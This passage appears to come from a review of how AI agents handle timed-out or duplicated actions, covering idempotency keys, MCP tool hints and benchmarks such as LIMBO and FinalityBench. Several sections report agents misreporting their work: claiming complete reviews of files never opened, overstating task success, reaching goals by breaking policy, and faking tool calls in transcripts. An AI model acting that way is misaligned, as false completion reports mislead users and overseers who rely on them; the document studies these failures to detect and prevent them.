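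Holding actions back can also encourage hallucinated success. While an email waits, Atomix returns a reply to the agent saying the message is queued. An agent that reads "queued" as "sent" and reports the task as done will be wrong if the transaction later fails. The harness should delay the final report until the transaction succeeds or fails.

### What keys leave unresolved after a crash

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested whether preventing duplicates is enough. The study's full system combined five safeguards:

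- It refused any action without valid authorisation.
- It wrote each action in a ledger before sending it and again when it finished.
- It sent an idempotency key, which the target system honoured.
- After a crash, it asked the target whether the action had taken effect. Xu calls this reconciliation.
- It stored sealed evidence of each result, so that later tampering would show.

Xu compared this system with three simpler setups. The first carried out actions even without valid authorisation, the second refused actions that lacked it, and the third did the same but also kept a lasting log. None of the three detected repeats. Xu also ran the full system with individual safeguards removed. A separate record in the target system showed what had happened.

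The agent's requests came from two language models, which had produced 96 responses to 24 invented cases before the tests began. Each request added an alert, wrote a support ticket or moved a case from one status to another. Xu replayed them with ten classes of fault:

| Where the fault occurs | Fault classes |
|---|---|
| Before the effect | Invalid authorisation; crash after the system reserves the action; crash while the action is in flight |
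| After the effect | Reply lost or delayed; crash before the ledger records completion |
| In the records | Failure to write evidence; failure to complete the ledger entry; tampering with evidence |
| In the run as a whole | Pause, restart or hard stop; replay or duplicate delivery |

Windows and Linux each had 7,513 trials, including 4,000 without a fault. In 200 trials with a crash after the effect or a replayed request, the full system never repeated an effect, while each simpler setup repeated an effect in 117 trials. The counts were identical on both platforms.

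Without reconciliation, the system still produced no duplicates in these 200 trials. But in all 100 trials with a crash after the effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened, whereas with reconciliation it always could. When Xu removed the ledger functions instead, the system again produced no duplicates, but all 170 effects in the relevant trials lacked a final entry in its records. The system recovered correctly in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 when the ledger was in place.

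Part of this ambiguity comes from the design of Xu's system. When a request repeats an unfinished action, the system reports the outcome as ambiguous instead of sending the request again. A client of Stripe's newer service could resend the request with the original key and learn the outcome from the reply. The study is therefore consistent with the view that a good contract makes repeats harmless, but it shows that a key resolves uncertainty only if the client resends the request with it or looks up the result. To do either after a crash, the client needs a record of what it sent.

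Xu could not confirm that lost and delayed replies had occurred as planned in the main experiment, so a supplement tested them again with better records. The full system repeated no effects in 100 trials, while each simpler setup repeated them in 66. The other 34 trials involved moving a case to a new status. The target allowed this only if the case still had its old status, so it rejected the second request. Such a condition can prevent duplicates without a key, though the simpler setups still could not determine what had happened.

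The extra safety slowed the system and sometimes left actions unresolved. The full system handled 3.0 actions a second on Windows and 41.9 on Linux, about a seventh of the rate of the simplest setup. When Xu prevented it from writing evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved because the system marked an action as finished only when it had proof.

The results cover one system and a target built for the same study. The thousands of trials reuse 24 cases, and the two platforms received the same requests, so their results are not two independent experiments. The trials did not involve a model. In live use, a model that receives an "ambiguous" result might call the tool again with different wording, and the system might then treat the call as a new action with a new key.

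### What a tool can declare about itself

For an agent to rely on a contract, it has to know that the contract exists. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing and calling tools. The version of its specification dated November 25, 2025 lets a tool's provider attach four optional hints:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
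| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside systems, such as the web | True |

If a provider leaves the hints out, an agent should assume by default that the tool can destroy data and that repeating a call is unsafe.

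Under the specification, these are hints that may not describe the tool correctly, and clients should not base decisions about using a tool on hints from servers they do not trust. A provider can set `idempotentHint` to true by mistake, and the protocol does not make the tool idempotent. When Mohammadi and colleagues mislabelled a tool, 300 emails escaped.

Even an accurate hint leaves out much of the contract, including how long the service stores a key, whether the key works in another region and what a repeated call returns. A tool that takes the key as an argument can be correctly marked idempotent, but that label covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't apply if the model supplies a new key on the second call.

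The word "destructive" can also mislead. A $40 charge adds a payment and deletes nothing, so a provider could fairly label the tool non-destructive. A harness that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions would then let a second charge through. To decide whether to retry, the harness needs to check `idempotentHint` and, for payments, confirm the details in the service's own documentation.

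### Services that offer no keys

Critics can object that a contract protects only users of services that offer one. Coverage is often partial even at large companies. Shopify's developer documentation lists credit card payments and subscription billing among the requests that accept idempotency keys. It describes most updates and deletions as naturally idempotent, with some exceptions. AWS lists which EC2 actions accept a key, so developers have to check each action they use.

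Defenders of this view can answer that a service can make repeats safe without a full key system. It can let the client choose the ID of a new record and refuse a second record with the same ID. It can also attach a condition to an update, like the status check that prevented duplicates in Xu's tests. A common format for keys would also help. Jena has written an internet standards draft for a key that clients would send in a standard part of a web request. The draft says that duplicate records of money transfers must not be allowed.

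A developer can also put an adapter in front of a service that doesn't accept keys. The adapter records the keys it has seen and blocks repeats from the agent. This handles a model that calls the tool twice, but not a reply lost between the adapter and the service. If the adapter sends a charge and gets no reply, it has to either retry or stop, as the agent did before. Only the service, or a reliable query to it, can establish whether the charge went through.

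So the objection holds for existing services that an agent's developer cannot change, and the harness still has to do the checking for those. The objection is weaker for tools that a company builds for its own agents, because the same team can write both the contract and the harness.

### The cost of a contract

*Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, a guide for programmers, says that making every request perfectly idempotent "isn't always easy". The simplest case is a request that changes only the service's own database, because a single transaction can save both the change and the idempotency key. A request that also calls a card processor is harder, because a crash can leave the two systems in different states. AWS lists applying idempotency where it isn't needed as a mistake.

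Xu's sevenfold slowdown is the largest measured, but it is a poor estimate of how much time keys add, because the full system also wrote a ledger, sealed its evidence and checked its history, and Xu did not time these parts separately. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a much smaller slowdown of 3.22 milliseconds per commit on average. Its prototype checks that the data and permissions behind a change are still valid and stores a receipt in the same transaction as the change, so that the agent can retry safely.

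Either slowdown is small for most agents, because they spend seconds on each call to a language model. Even Xu's full system could handle about 42 actions a second on Linux. It needed about 10 kilobytes of extra storage per action, or 10 megabytes for an agent that makes 1,000 charges a month. In the earlier example, an agent with that workload made one double charge a month on average, which these safeguards could prevent. The slowdown could matter more for a high-volume service, but its developers could reserve the full safeguards for actions such as payments, where a duplicate does real harm.

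## Fourth view: success should be judged from records the agent does not write

An idempotency key can stop a customer from paying twice, but someone still has to decide whether the agent completed the task, often based on the agent's closing message. The fourth view is that people should ignore that message and judge the work from records the agent can't write, such as the billing service's list of charges.

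The case for this view is that the model that mistook a timeout for a success also writes the closing report, from the same conversation. If it acted as though the $40 charge had gone through, its report will probably repeat the error. Even a correct report adds no evidence to what the tools returned, so it can't show whether an action succeeded if the tool results don't.

According to a 2026 post on tianpan.co, companies that close tickets when an agent writes "done" or "sent" are using generated text as a record of what was done, and should rely instead on the tool's receipt, such as the ID of a new ticket. That would prevent many false successes. But the post also treats a missing ID as proof that nothing happened, which is wrong if the service created the ticket and its reply got lost. A reliable record has to come from the service that carried out the action, whether or not its reply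 reached the agent.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' reports differ from the work they did when their tools function normally. They asked 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for all eight commercial models to read in full. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

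A program then worked out from the transcript which files each agent had opened. The test was lenient, because a single line unique to a file was enough to count it as opened. When a review was incomplete, a judge model classified the report as disclosing the gap, omitting it or claiming a complete review.

Agents failed to touch every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and they reported most of those runs misleadingly. The first four columns of figures are shares of all runs:

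| Model | Touched every file | Disclosed the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96.2% |
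| All 12 models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% | 80.4% |

In these tests, a claim of a complete review was more likely to be false than true. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where they touched every file, only 47% of the claims would be true.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs, reported that it had read all 240 in full, and missed the three errors that the researchers had planted. Other reports were misleading even though they contained no false statements. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. That was true, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules.

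Agents that made the false claims missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that disclosed a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

More thorough work did not make the reports on incomplete reviews more accurate. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues compared runs in which six models had to hand parts of the review to subagents with runs in which the models had to work alone. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183, because there were fewer incomplete reviews.

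These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. The researchers made the collections demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also did not test GPT-6 Astra, which misled users much less often than Sol in OpenAI's own tests.

### False claims in real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied sessions that developers had agreed to publish. They first collected claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They were able to classify 339 of them, some under more than one heading:

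| Category | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Part of the work was missing (110); the code did not work under a promised condition (71); the agent took an intermediate step as proof of the final result (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong result of a check (21); wrong account of an action (13); wrong number (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported cause (25); incorrect technical rule (17) |
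| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Work credited to the wrong object (13) or the wrong version (12); information credited to the wrong source (3) |

The 69.3% is a share of claims that users had already caught, so it does not measure how often agents overstate success. To estimate how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues checked 435 other reports against the record of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.2%), and 100 of those had two or more.

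In one case, a user wanted an agent to resolve conflicts in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main repository, while the pull request tracked another contributor's copy. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. After a failed attempt to fix this, the agent found the right destination, uploaded the work there and confirmed that the pull request had changed. The tools' success messages had all been accurate the first time, and the mistake could be found only by checking the pull request.

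Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the preceding record. Their list of error types guides the comparison. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, the results were:

| | Baseline | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims detected | 59.7% | 87.0% |
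| Alarms that were correct | 78.8% | 90.9% |
| Macro-F1, the average score for detecting faithful and unfaithful claims | 80.4% | 93.1% |

The detector therefore missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, while the baseline missed two in five. The methods differed in more than the list of error types, so the comparison does not show how much the list contributed.

Transcripts are good evidence about an agent's own actions, such as which files it opened, but weaker evidence about their effects on other systems. After the $40 charge times out, a detector that reads the transcript can flag the claim "payment complete" as unsupported but can't determine whether the customer paid.

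A transcript is also useful only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR into agents that, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

### Grading the final state or every effect

The simplest way to grade an agent without relying on its report is to inspect the final state. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the state of business software before and after each task. In *Executable Ground Truth*, Dhatri C and Yashwanth had six models repair faulty software, then tested each repair by running a program that reproduces the original fault. The three models with step-by-step reasoning each fixed all five faults, while the three without it each fixed one. Most of the unfixed faults remained because the models never finished,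 which a grader of written reports would not see.

A final-state grade can miss an error that someone has since corrected. Suppose the agent charges the customer $40, loses the reply and charges another $40. It then notices the duplicate and refunds it. Let b be the amount the customer has paid after refunds, and n the number of charges for the invoice. A check on the final balance requires b = $40. A check on the effect ledger requires b = $40 and n = 1:

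| Entries in the ledger | b | n | Final balance | Effect ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge $40 | $40 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Charge $40, charge $40, refund $40 | $40 | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Charge $40, charge $40 | $80 | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| No entries | $0 | 0 | Fail | Fail |

The refund does not undo all the harm, because the customer was $40 short for a while, which may have made another payment bounce. A final-state check could catch the duplicate if it also examined the list of payments, but a developer would have to plan such a check for every kind of action. Li avoids this problem by grading runs only from the effect ledger, which the simulated services keep.

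*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the grade into three parts, each worth 0 or 1. G is 1 if the final state meets the goal, P is 1 if the agent broke no rule on the way, and E is 1 if the evidence the agent received supports its report. The joint score is J = G × P × E. Under the benchmark's rules, a later repair does not erase a violation, so an agent that made a forbidden duplicate charge and then refunded it could score G = 1 but would have P = 0 and J = 0.

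### Paired worlds

An agent can succeed by luck even when the records are perfect. Suppose 80% of pending payments eventually settle. An agent that ships the goods without checking will be right 80% of the time. But if each test in which the payment settles is paired with one that looks the same but ends with a failed payment, the agent will be right in only one test of each pair.

Li built pairs of this kind with timed-out actions. Sharma (2026), in *FinalityBench*, and Zhu and colleagues use pairs too, but the agent has to resolve the uncertainty in different ways:

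| Benchmark | What differs between the twins | How the agent can find out | What the grader uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's tests | Whether a timed-out action took effect | Query the service, after any delay | Effect ledger |
| FinalityBench | Whether a pending payment will settle or fail | Wait, then query the payment processor | The merchant's financial result |
| AGIBenchmark | Whether an action with an unconfirmed reply took effect | Query the state | Final state and event log |

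In FinalityBench, a merchant's agent handles an order with a pending payment. It can ship the goods, resubmit the payment, issue a refund, wait or hand the case to an analyst. The benchmark has 321 tasks, including 45 pairs. When the agent decides, the merchant's four systems show the same information in both tasks of a pair, and a query to the processor returns "unknown". Sharma grades each decision by how much money the merchant loses compared with a reference policy that knows when and how the payment will resolve.

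Sharma ran nine hand-written policies, including the reference, on every task under five random patterns of faults. These four show why the pairs matter:

| Policy | Correct, all tasks | Loss if the payment settles | Loss if it fails | Average loss on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at the first sign of payment | 65.7% | $113 | $394 | $254 |
| Act at random | 21.5% | $278 | $228 | $253 |
| Alternate between reading records and deciding | 54.0% | $223 | $11 | $117 |
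| Take irreversible steps only after the processor gives a final answer | 85.4% | $199 | $8 | $104 |

Shipping early ranks second in accuracy among the policies without inside knowledge, but on the pairs it loses as much money as acting at random. Repeating the tests also shows when a policy succeeded by luck. The policy that alternates between reading and deciding was correct under all five fault patterns on only 17.4% of tasks, while waiting for a final answer was correct under all five on 85.4%, the same as its single-run score.

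Language models did well on a smaller set of 86 runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose correctly in 93.0% of them, the same as the policy that waits for a final answer, though its average loss was $13.99 compared with the policy's $6.30. Across the three models that completed the test, agents queried the processor in 99.6% of runs and took an irreversible step too early in only 0.4%. The models were told in the prompt that a submitted payment has no outcome until the processor produces one, but not which tool to use. This is good evidence for the first view, that models can check their own work, at least when a reliable query is available.

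AGIBenchmark gave less encouraging results. Zhu and colleagues ran 15 open-weight models on 12 tasks that require a lasting change, such as a booking or a refund. The first attempt at this change returned "submitted", "pending" or "processing". It had taken effect in one world and had not in the other. Each model did every task once in each world:

| Condition | Tasks completed, of 180 |
|---|---|
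| Clear reply | 70 |
| Unconfirmed reply, action took effect | 67 |
| Unconfirmed reply, action did not take effect | 14 |

If the benchmark had included only the world in which the action took effect, the agents would have seemed almost unaffected by the unconfirmed reply. The second world, in which the action did not take effect, showed that many of them assumed success. Of the 310 runs in which the unconfirmed reply occurred, the agent's first successful follow-up was a query about the affected object in 63 and a retry in 12. In the other 235 it made neither successfully, and in 214 of those it submitted the task as finished. Across these 235 runs, agents completed the task in 52 of the 119 where the action had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it had not.

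The strongest models tested were also affected. Qwen3.6 27B completed 11 of 12 tasks with clear replies but only 11 of 24 with unconfirmed ones, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 11 of 12 to 12 of 24. Most of these errors were hallucinated successes. Of the 157 runs where the action had taken effect and the agent saw the unconfirmed reply, at most 17 could have produced duplicates. But a word such as "submitted" sounds more like success than a timeout does, and these open-weight models are weaker than the leading commercial ones, so the balance between hallucinated successes and duplicates could differ with timeouts or stronger models.

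### When records are late, wrong or missing

Records can mislead a grader as well as an agent. In FinalityBench, the processor, the ledger, the accounting system and the bank feed can disagree for minutes. If a message about one payment arrives twice, the ledger and the bank feed both show two entries, although the money moved only once. A grader that counted those entries would wrongly report a duplicate charge. Following the majority of the four systems does not solve this, since a policy that did so was correct in only 33.5% of runs.

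Defenders of this view can reply that a grader has more time than an agent. The agent in FinalityBench has eight simulated minutes to ship the goods, while Sharma lets events continue well past that deadline before grading. A late record is also better evidence than the agent's report, because a delay at the bank does not depend on how the model read a timeout.

But Sharma grades from a hidden log of everything that happened, and no company has one. A company has to compare imperfect records, which will leave some cases unresolved. Yang and colleagues left 56 of the 395 claims they collected unclassified because the records did not establish the state of the work, and "unknown" is the only defensible grade for such cases.

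Many tasks have no end state to check, which is a harder problem. For example, reviewing 240 proofs leaves them unchanged, so their final state can't show whether the agent read them. The transcript shows which files the agent opened but not how well it read them. In 17.8% of the runs where agents touched every file, they covered less than half the lines. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single proof with a planted error, and the model sometimes approved it after restating the faulty step in corrected form.

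An evaluator can plant errors in a set of proofs and count how many the agent finds, but a user with real proofs has no such count. For tasks that involve answering questions from documents, Zhu and colleagues check whether each answer cites the section that supports it. This tests part of the work, but a competent reader still has to assess the quality of a judgement. The fourth view is therefore most convincing for charges, bookings, emails and deletions, which leave a record elsewhere.

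### A correct result reached the wrong way

An agent can also reach the right end state by breaking rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They examined three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop, with four attempts per task. A run kept its success only if it also passed six checks:

- The agent followed company policy.
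- It described the policy correctly.
- It reported data correctly.
- It had carried out the actions it claimed.
- It respected the user's wishes.
- It answered the user's questions.

If U is the original grade and I₁ to I₆ are the results of the checks, each 0 or 1, the stricter grade is U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆. A single failure reduces it to zero:

| Model | Shop, original | Shop, stricter | Airline, original | Airline, stricter |
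|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Of the runs counted as successes, 27–78% failed at least one check, depending on the model and the setting. Under the stricter grade, Kimi beat Mistral on the shop tasks, reversing their original ranking. After the user confirmed an action, GPT-5 repeatedly promised to carry it out but never made the tool call, and some of these runs still counted as successes.

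GPT-5 did the checking, but people later read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94–95% of them. The percentages are a poor measure of severity because a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden refund. AGIBenchmark, which checks a narrower set of rules with code, found far fewer problems. Of 276 runs that reached the goal and had all three scores, only three broke a rule and eight had insufficient evidence. The models and tasks differ too, but much of the gap probably comes from what each benchmark counts as a violation.

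Cao and colleagues also found errors in τ-bench's grading. Grading by state depends on how accurately the evaluator describes the correct state, and some tasks left out legitimate ways to solve the problem, so a correct change to the database could count as a failure. Sometimes the simulated user approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no chance to act, and the benchmark could record an accidental success.

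*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) points out that corrupt success and false success do not overlap, because the end state is right in corrupt success and wrong in false success. A defender of the fourth view can therefore accept the objection and use both the effect ledger, which shows what changed, and a transcript kept by the harness, which shows how the agent did it. Some checks, such as whether the agent described a policy correctly, still require a person or program to interpret text.

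Checking records after a run is also too late to prevent the second $40 charge. The harness can still prevent a false report by withholding "paid" until the billing service lists the charge. Yang and colleagues recommend stating the evidence for each claim and what remains unchecked. For the timed-out charge, the agent could report that it sent the request at 12:00 and that the billing service had not confirmed a payment by 12:03.

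They also suggest grading reports separately from the work, by comparing an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report of the same run. The overcautious version matters because a grader that penalises only false claims would favour agents that leave things out. Grok-4.6, for example, falsely claimed a complete review in only 8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 12 models, but did not mention the gap in 54%.

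## Can reading the state back prevent duplicate actions?

Reading the state back can prevent a duplicate if the service already shows the action's effect when the agent checks. It can fail if the original request is still in flight, and redelivery gives the agent no reason to check. Li built the LIMBO benchmark to measure how often current models duplicate actions in each of these situations.

### What LIMBO tests

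LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents use them for routine jobs, such as billing several customers and notifying the finance team, or releasing an urgent software fix in about ten steps. Each job ends with an instruction to do every action exactly once. In most runs, one write goes wrong in one of twelve ways:

| Reply to the agent | What may have happened |
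|---|---|
| Timeout | The write never ran; it ran and the reply was lost; it runs after 90 seconds; or it runs after a delay of between 40 seconds and two hours |
| Server error (code 500) | The write never ran, or it ran |
| Timeout on a batch of rows | The first half of the rows went in |
| Success | The write ran twice |
| Clear error | Nothing ran, because of a brief fault, a rate limit, a long outage or a renamed field |

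Every model faces the same faults at the same points. After a fault, the agent can query the service, wait, try again or ask a simulated on-call operator. The operator looks up what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. The agent can also finish with a list of operations it is unsure about. Li grades each run from an effect ledger.

The simulated services resemble real ones. Of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat, only charging a customer and posting to Mastodon accept an idempotency key. Some queries always return current data, while others lag by two or three minutes. The simulated version of the social network X has no way to look up a post.

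Li ran nine models from five companies in a minimal harness. Four models also ran in one or more of three harnesses that developers use: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Including the tests of remedies, there were 25,930 runs.

### Why checking cannot always work

Suppose the billing service accepts no idempotency keys, and the $40 charge times out at time t₀. In one possible world, the charge never runs. In another, it runs δ seconds after the timeout. Queries lag by λ seconds. Now take any policy that acts only on what the agent observes, and that always gets the customer charged within T seconds in the world where the original never runs. Li's proof has four steps:

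1. If the original never runs, the customer pays only if the agent sends the charge again. A policy that always finishes must therefore resend it by t₀ + T.
2. If the original runs late, it becomes visible only at t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, every query returns the same answer as in the world where it never runs.
3. If δ is larger than T, the moment for resending comes before the late charge is visible. The agent has seen the same evidence in both worlds, so it resends in both.
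4. The original charge then takes effect as well, and the customer pays $80.

Li states the result for δ > T + λ, but these steps work for any δ above T. Choosing at random does not help, because the same evidence leads to the same probabilities in both worlds. Waiting before resending helps only if the original charge runs during the wait. An hour is long enough for a charge that runs after 90 seconds, but not for one that runs after two hours.

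This is why Liu and colleagues do not accept "not found" alone as a reason to retry. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their verify-before-retry wrapper leaves a "small window" for duplicates when a service accepts no keys. The proof shows this window can last as long as a request can stay in flight.

The agent can avoid the problem if the service guarantees that a request takes effect within Δ seconds of the timeout or not at all. The agent then waits until t₀ + Δ + λ, queries the account and can trust the answer. Without that guarantee, it can still avoid duplicates by sometimes leaving the job unfinished and asking a person to resolve it.

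### Why an idempotency key is enough

Li's second proof covers a service that carries out the request for each key at most once and answers every repeat with the original result. If a batch was interrupted, a repeat with the same key must resume it where it stopped. The agent sends the request with a key and resends both until it receives an acknowledgement.

The effect cannot happen twice, because the original request, every retry and any copy made by the network carry the same key. The service acknowledges the request only if the effect is in place, so the effect must also happen at least once.

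The proof assumes that the first attempt includes the key, that the service stores the key for as long as copies can still arrive, and that an acknowledgement eventually gets through.

### How often agents duplicated an action

Li groups six of the nine models as frontier models and treats MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini as weaker. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate:

| What happened to the write | Frontier models | Weaker models |
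|---|---|---|
| It ran, and the agent saw a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, and the agent saw a server error | 8% | 47% |
| It ran 90 seconds later | 56% | about 70% |
| It ran twice, and the agent saw a success | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models nearly always handled a lost reply correctly, because they usually queried the service before acting. Weaker models were more likely to assume that a server error meant the action had failed. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, received error 500 and immediately sent the email again, although the first had gone out.

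When the write had never run, agents completed the job in 99% of runs and created a duplicate in 0.6%, so they did not avoid duplicates simply by refusing to act.

The models differed most on late commits and on faults that a read-back can resolve (a lost reply, a misleading server error or a half-finished batch). The last column shows exactly-once success, the share of runs in which every required effect happened and none happened too often:

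| Model | Duplicates, read-back can resolve the fault | Duplicates, late commit | Duplicates, redelivery | Exactly-once success, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
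| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned runs, so Li left it out of the combined figures.

Redelivery rates are almost identical for the other eight models because the agent gets no warning. The 74% therefore mostly reflects the benchmark's mix of tools, about a quarter of which were safe to repeat.

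### How careful agents still created duplicates

An agent that checks before retrying can still create a duplicate if the original action takes effect late. In two runs of the same job, the agent had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and the post timed out. Claude Opus 5.5 listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. It then listed the posts once more, finished the remaining steps and reported the job as completed. The delayed original also went up, so LinkedIn had two announcements. GPT-6 Astra also checked the list, but it asked the operator instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once.

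In 297 runs with a late commit, the agent sent the write again within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of those runs ended with a duplicate. The others presumably involved writes that were safe to repeat. Another 123 agents waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them created a duplicate.

Nearly all the agents that waited were using a service with a lagging query. They waited for the documented lag but counted it from the error message. Suppose an agent sends an email at 12:00:00 and gets a timeout at 12:00:30. The email goes out at 12:01:30, and the list of sent mail lags by two minutes, so the email shows up there at 12:03:30. An agent that waits two minutes after the timeout checks at 12:02:30, finds nothing and sends a second email. To be safe, the agent would also have to allow for the time the request spent in flight, which is undocumented.

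In 84 runs with a late commit, the agent never resent the write, and 99% of them ended with exactly one effect. But an agent that never resent any write would leave the job undone whenever the original request had been lost.

### How much depends on the model and how much on the contract

To compare the two influences, Li fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a run contains a duplicate. Its inputs are the language model, the type of fault and the tool contract, meaning whether the write accepts a key, is idempotent or can be looked up. Li then used a Shapley decomposition, which measures how much each input improves the prediction, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

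| Share of explained variance | Read-back can resolve the fault | Late commits and redelivery |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

If a lookup can reveal what happened, the choice of model matters most, because only some models perform the lookup. For late commits and redelivery, the choice of model matters less than whether the service accepts an idempotency key or the write is safe to repeat without one.

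These shares depend on which models and tools Li included. In the tests with several harnesses, which used only frontier models, the language model's share for faults that a read-back can resolve fell from 53% to 39%. The 81% also understates what a model can do about late commits, because it combines them with redelivery, where the choice of model made almost no difference. On late commits alone, Astra created duplicates in 25% of runs and Grok in 72%. A better model can reduce these duplicates by asking for help, but it can't finish every such job exactly once without a key.

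### Comparing the remedies

Li tried several remedies with four models: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash. The table gives the average exactly-once success across runs with a fault:

| Remedy | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|
| Hidden automatic retries | 50% |
| None | 72% |
| Verify-before-retry wrapper | 72% |
| Five sentences of advice in the prompt | 75% |
| Guard | 76% |
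| Software that sees the true current state | 80% |
| Software that also sees requests in flight | 87% |
| Guard, with keys accepted on every write | 99% |

Hidden retries did the most harm. As client libraries often do, the software resent requests up to three times after a timeout or server error before returning anything to the model, so every lost reply to an unprotected write caused a duplicate.

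The guard is code in the harness that extends the verify-before-retry wrapper. It attaches keys where the service accepts them, repeats a query after the documented lag, blocks any retry it cannot check, and reports unknown outcomes to the model. With the guard, MAI-Code's success rose from 59% to 76%, while Claude's stayed at 77% because Claude already checked most writes itself.

The two versions with perfect information are not available in practice, but they show the limit of any remedy outside the service. Software with access to the exact current state still cannot detect a charge that has not happened yet. Software that also has access to requests in flight avoids those duplicates, and 95% of its remaining failures came from redelivery on writes without keys. Even a perfect harness would have failed in about one run in eight of this test.

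The choice of harness made little difference. With the same models, agents created duplicates in 27% of runs in Copilot CLI, 29% in Hermes, 30% in Codex CLI and 26% in the minimal harness. But Li gave all four the same tools and nearly the same instructions, so this result applies only to their other features. Harness code can still matter, since hidden retries alone lowered success by 22 points.

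### When a check makes things worse

Agents duplicated writes less often when they could not look them up. Among writes that had taken effect or were about to, frontier models duplicated 13% of those they could not look up, 28% of unprotected writes with a query that returned the current state, and 31% of unprotected writes with a query that lagged behind it.

The reason is that agents without a query asked the operator in 87% of cases, and the operator found out what had happened. Agents with a query usually relied on it, even though it could not show a request in flight. Checking first still helps when only the reply was lost, provided the query returns current data. Agents that checked before resending duplicated 0.8% of those writes with a current query and 13.4% with a lagging one.

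This result doesn't justify removing queries from services, because it rests on a single tool. Only posts to X had no read-back. The result also depends on an operator who can always find the truth, which a real company may not have. An agent should instead treat "not found" as unknown until the possible delays have passed, and ask for help if it can't wait.

The guard caused a similar problem for GPT-6 Sol. The model was told that the guard would check before any identical retry. On late commits, it then asked the operator in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and checked and resent the write in 88%, up from 59%. The guard could not detect requests in flight either, so duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

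Li infers that the promise of a check discouraged the model from asking a person. The change in behaviour fits this explanation, but Li tested removing the message only with the two models that the guard helped most, and their duplicate rate stayed at 36%. The same test with GPT-6 Sol would be more informative. Until that test is done, it seems safer for a harness to tell the model that the outcome is unknown without suggesting that a query will resolve it.

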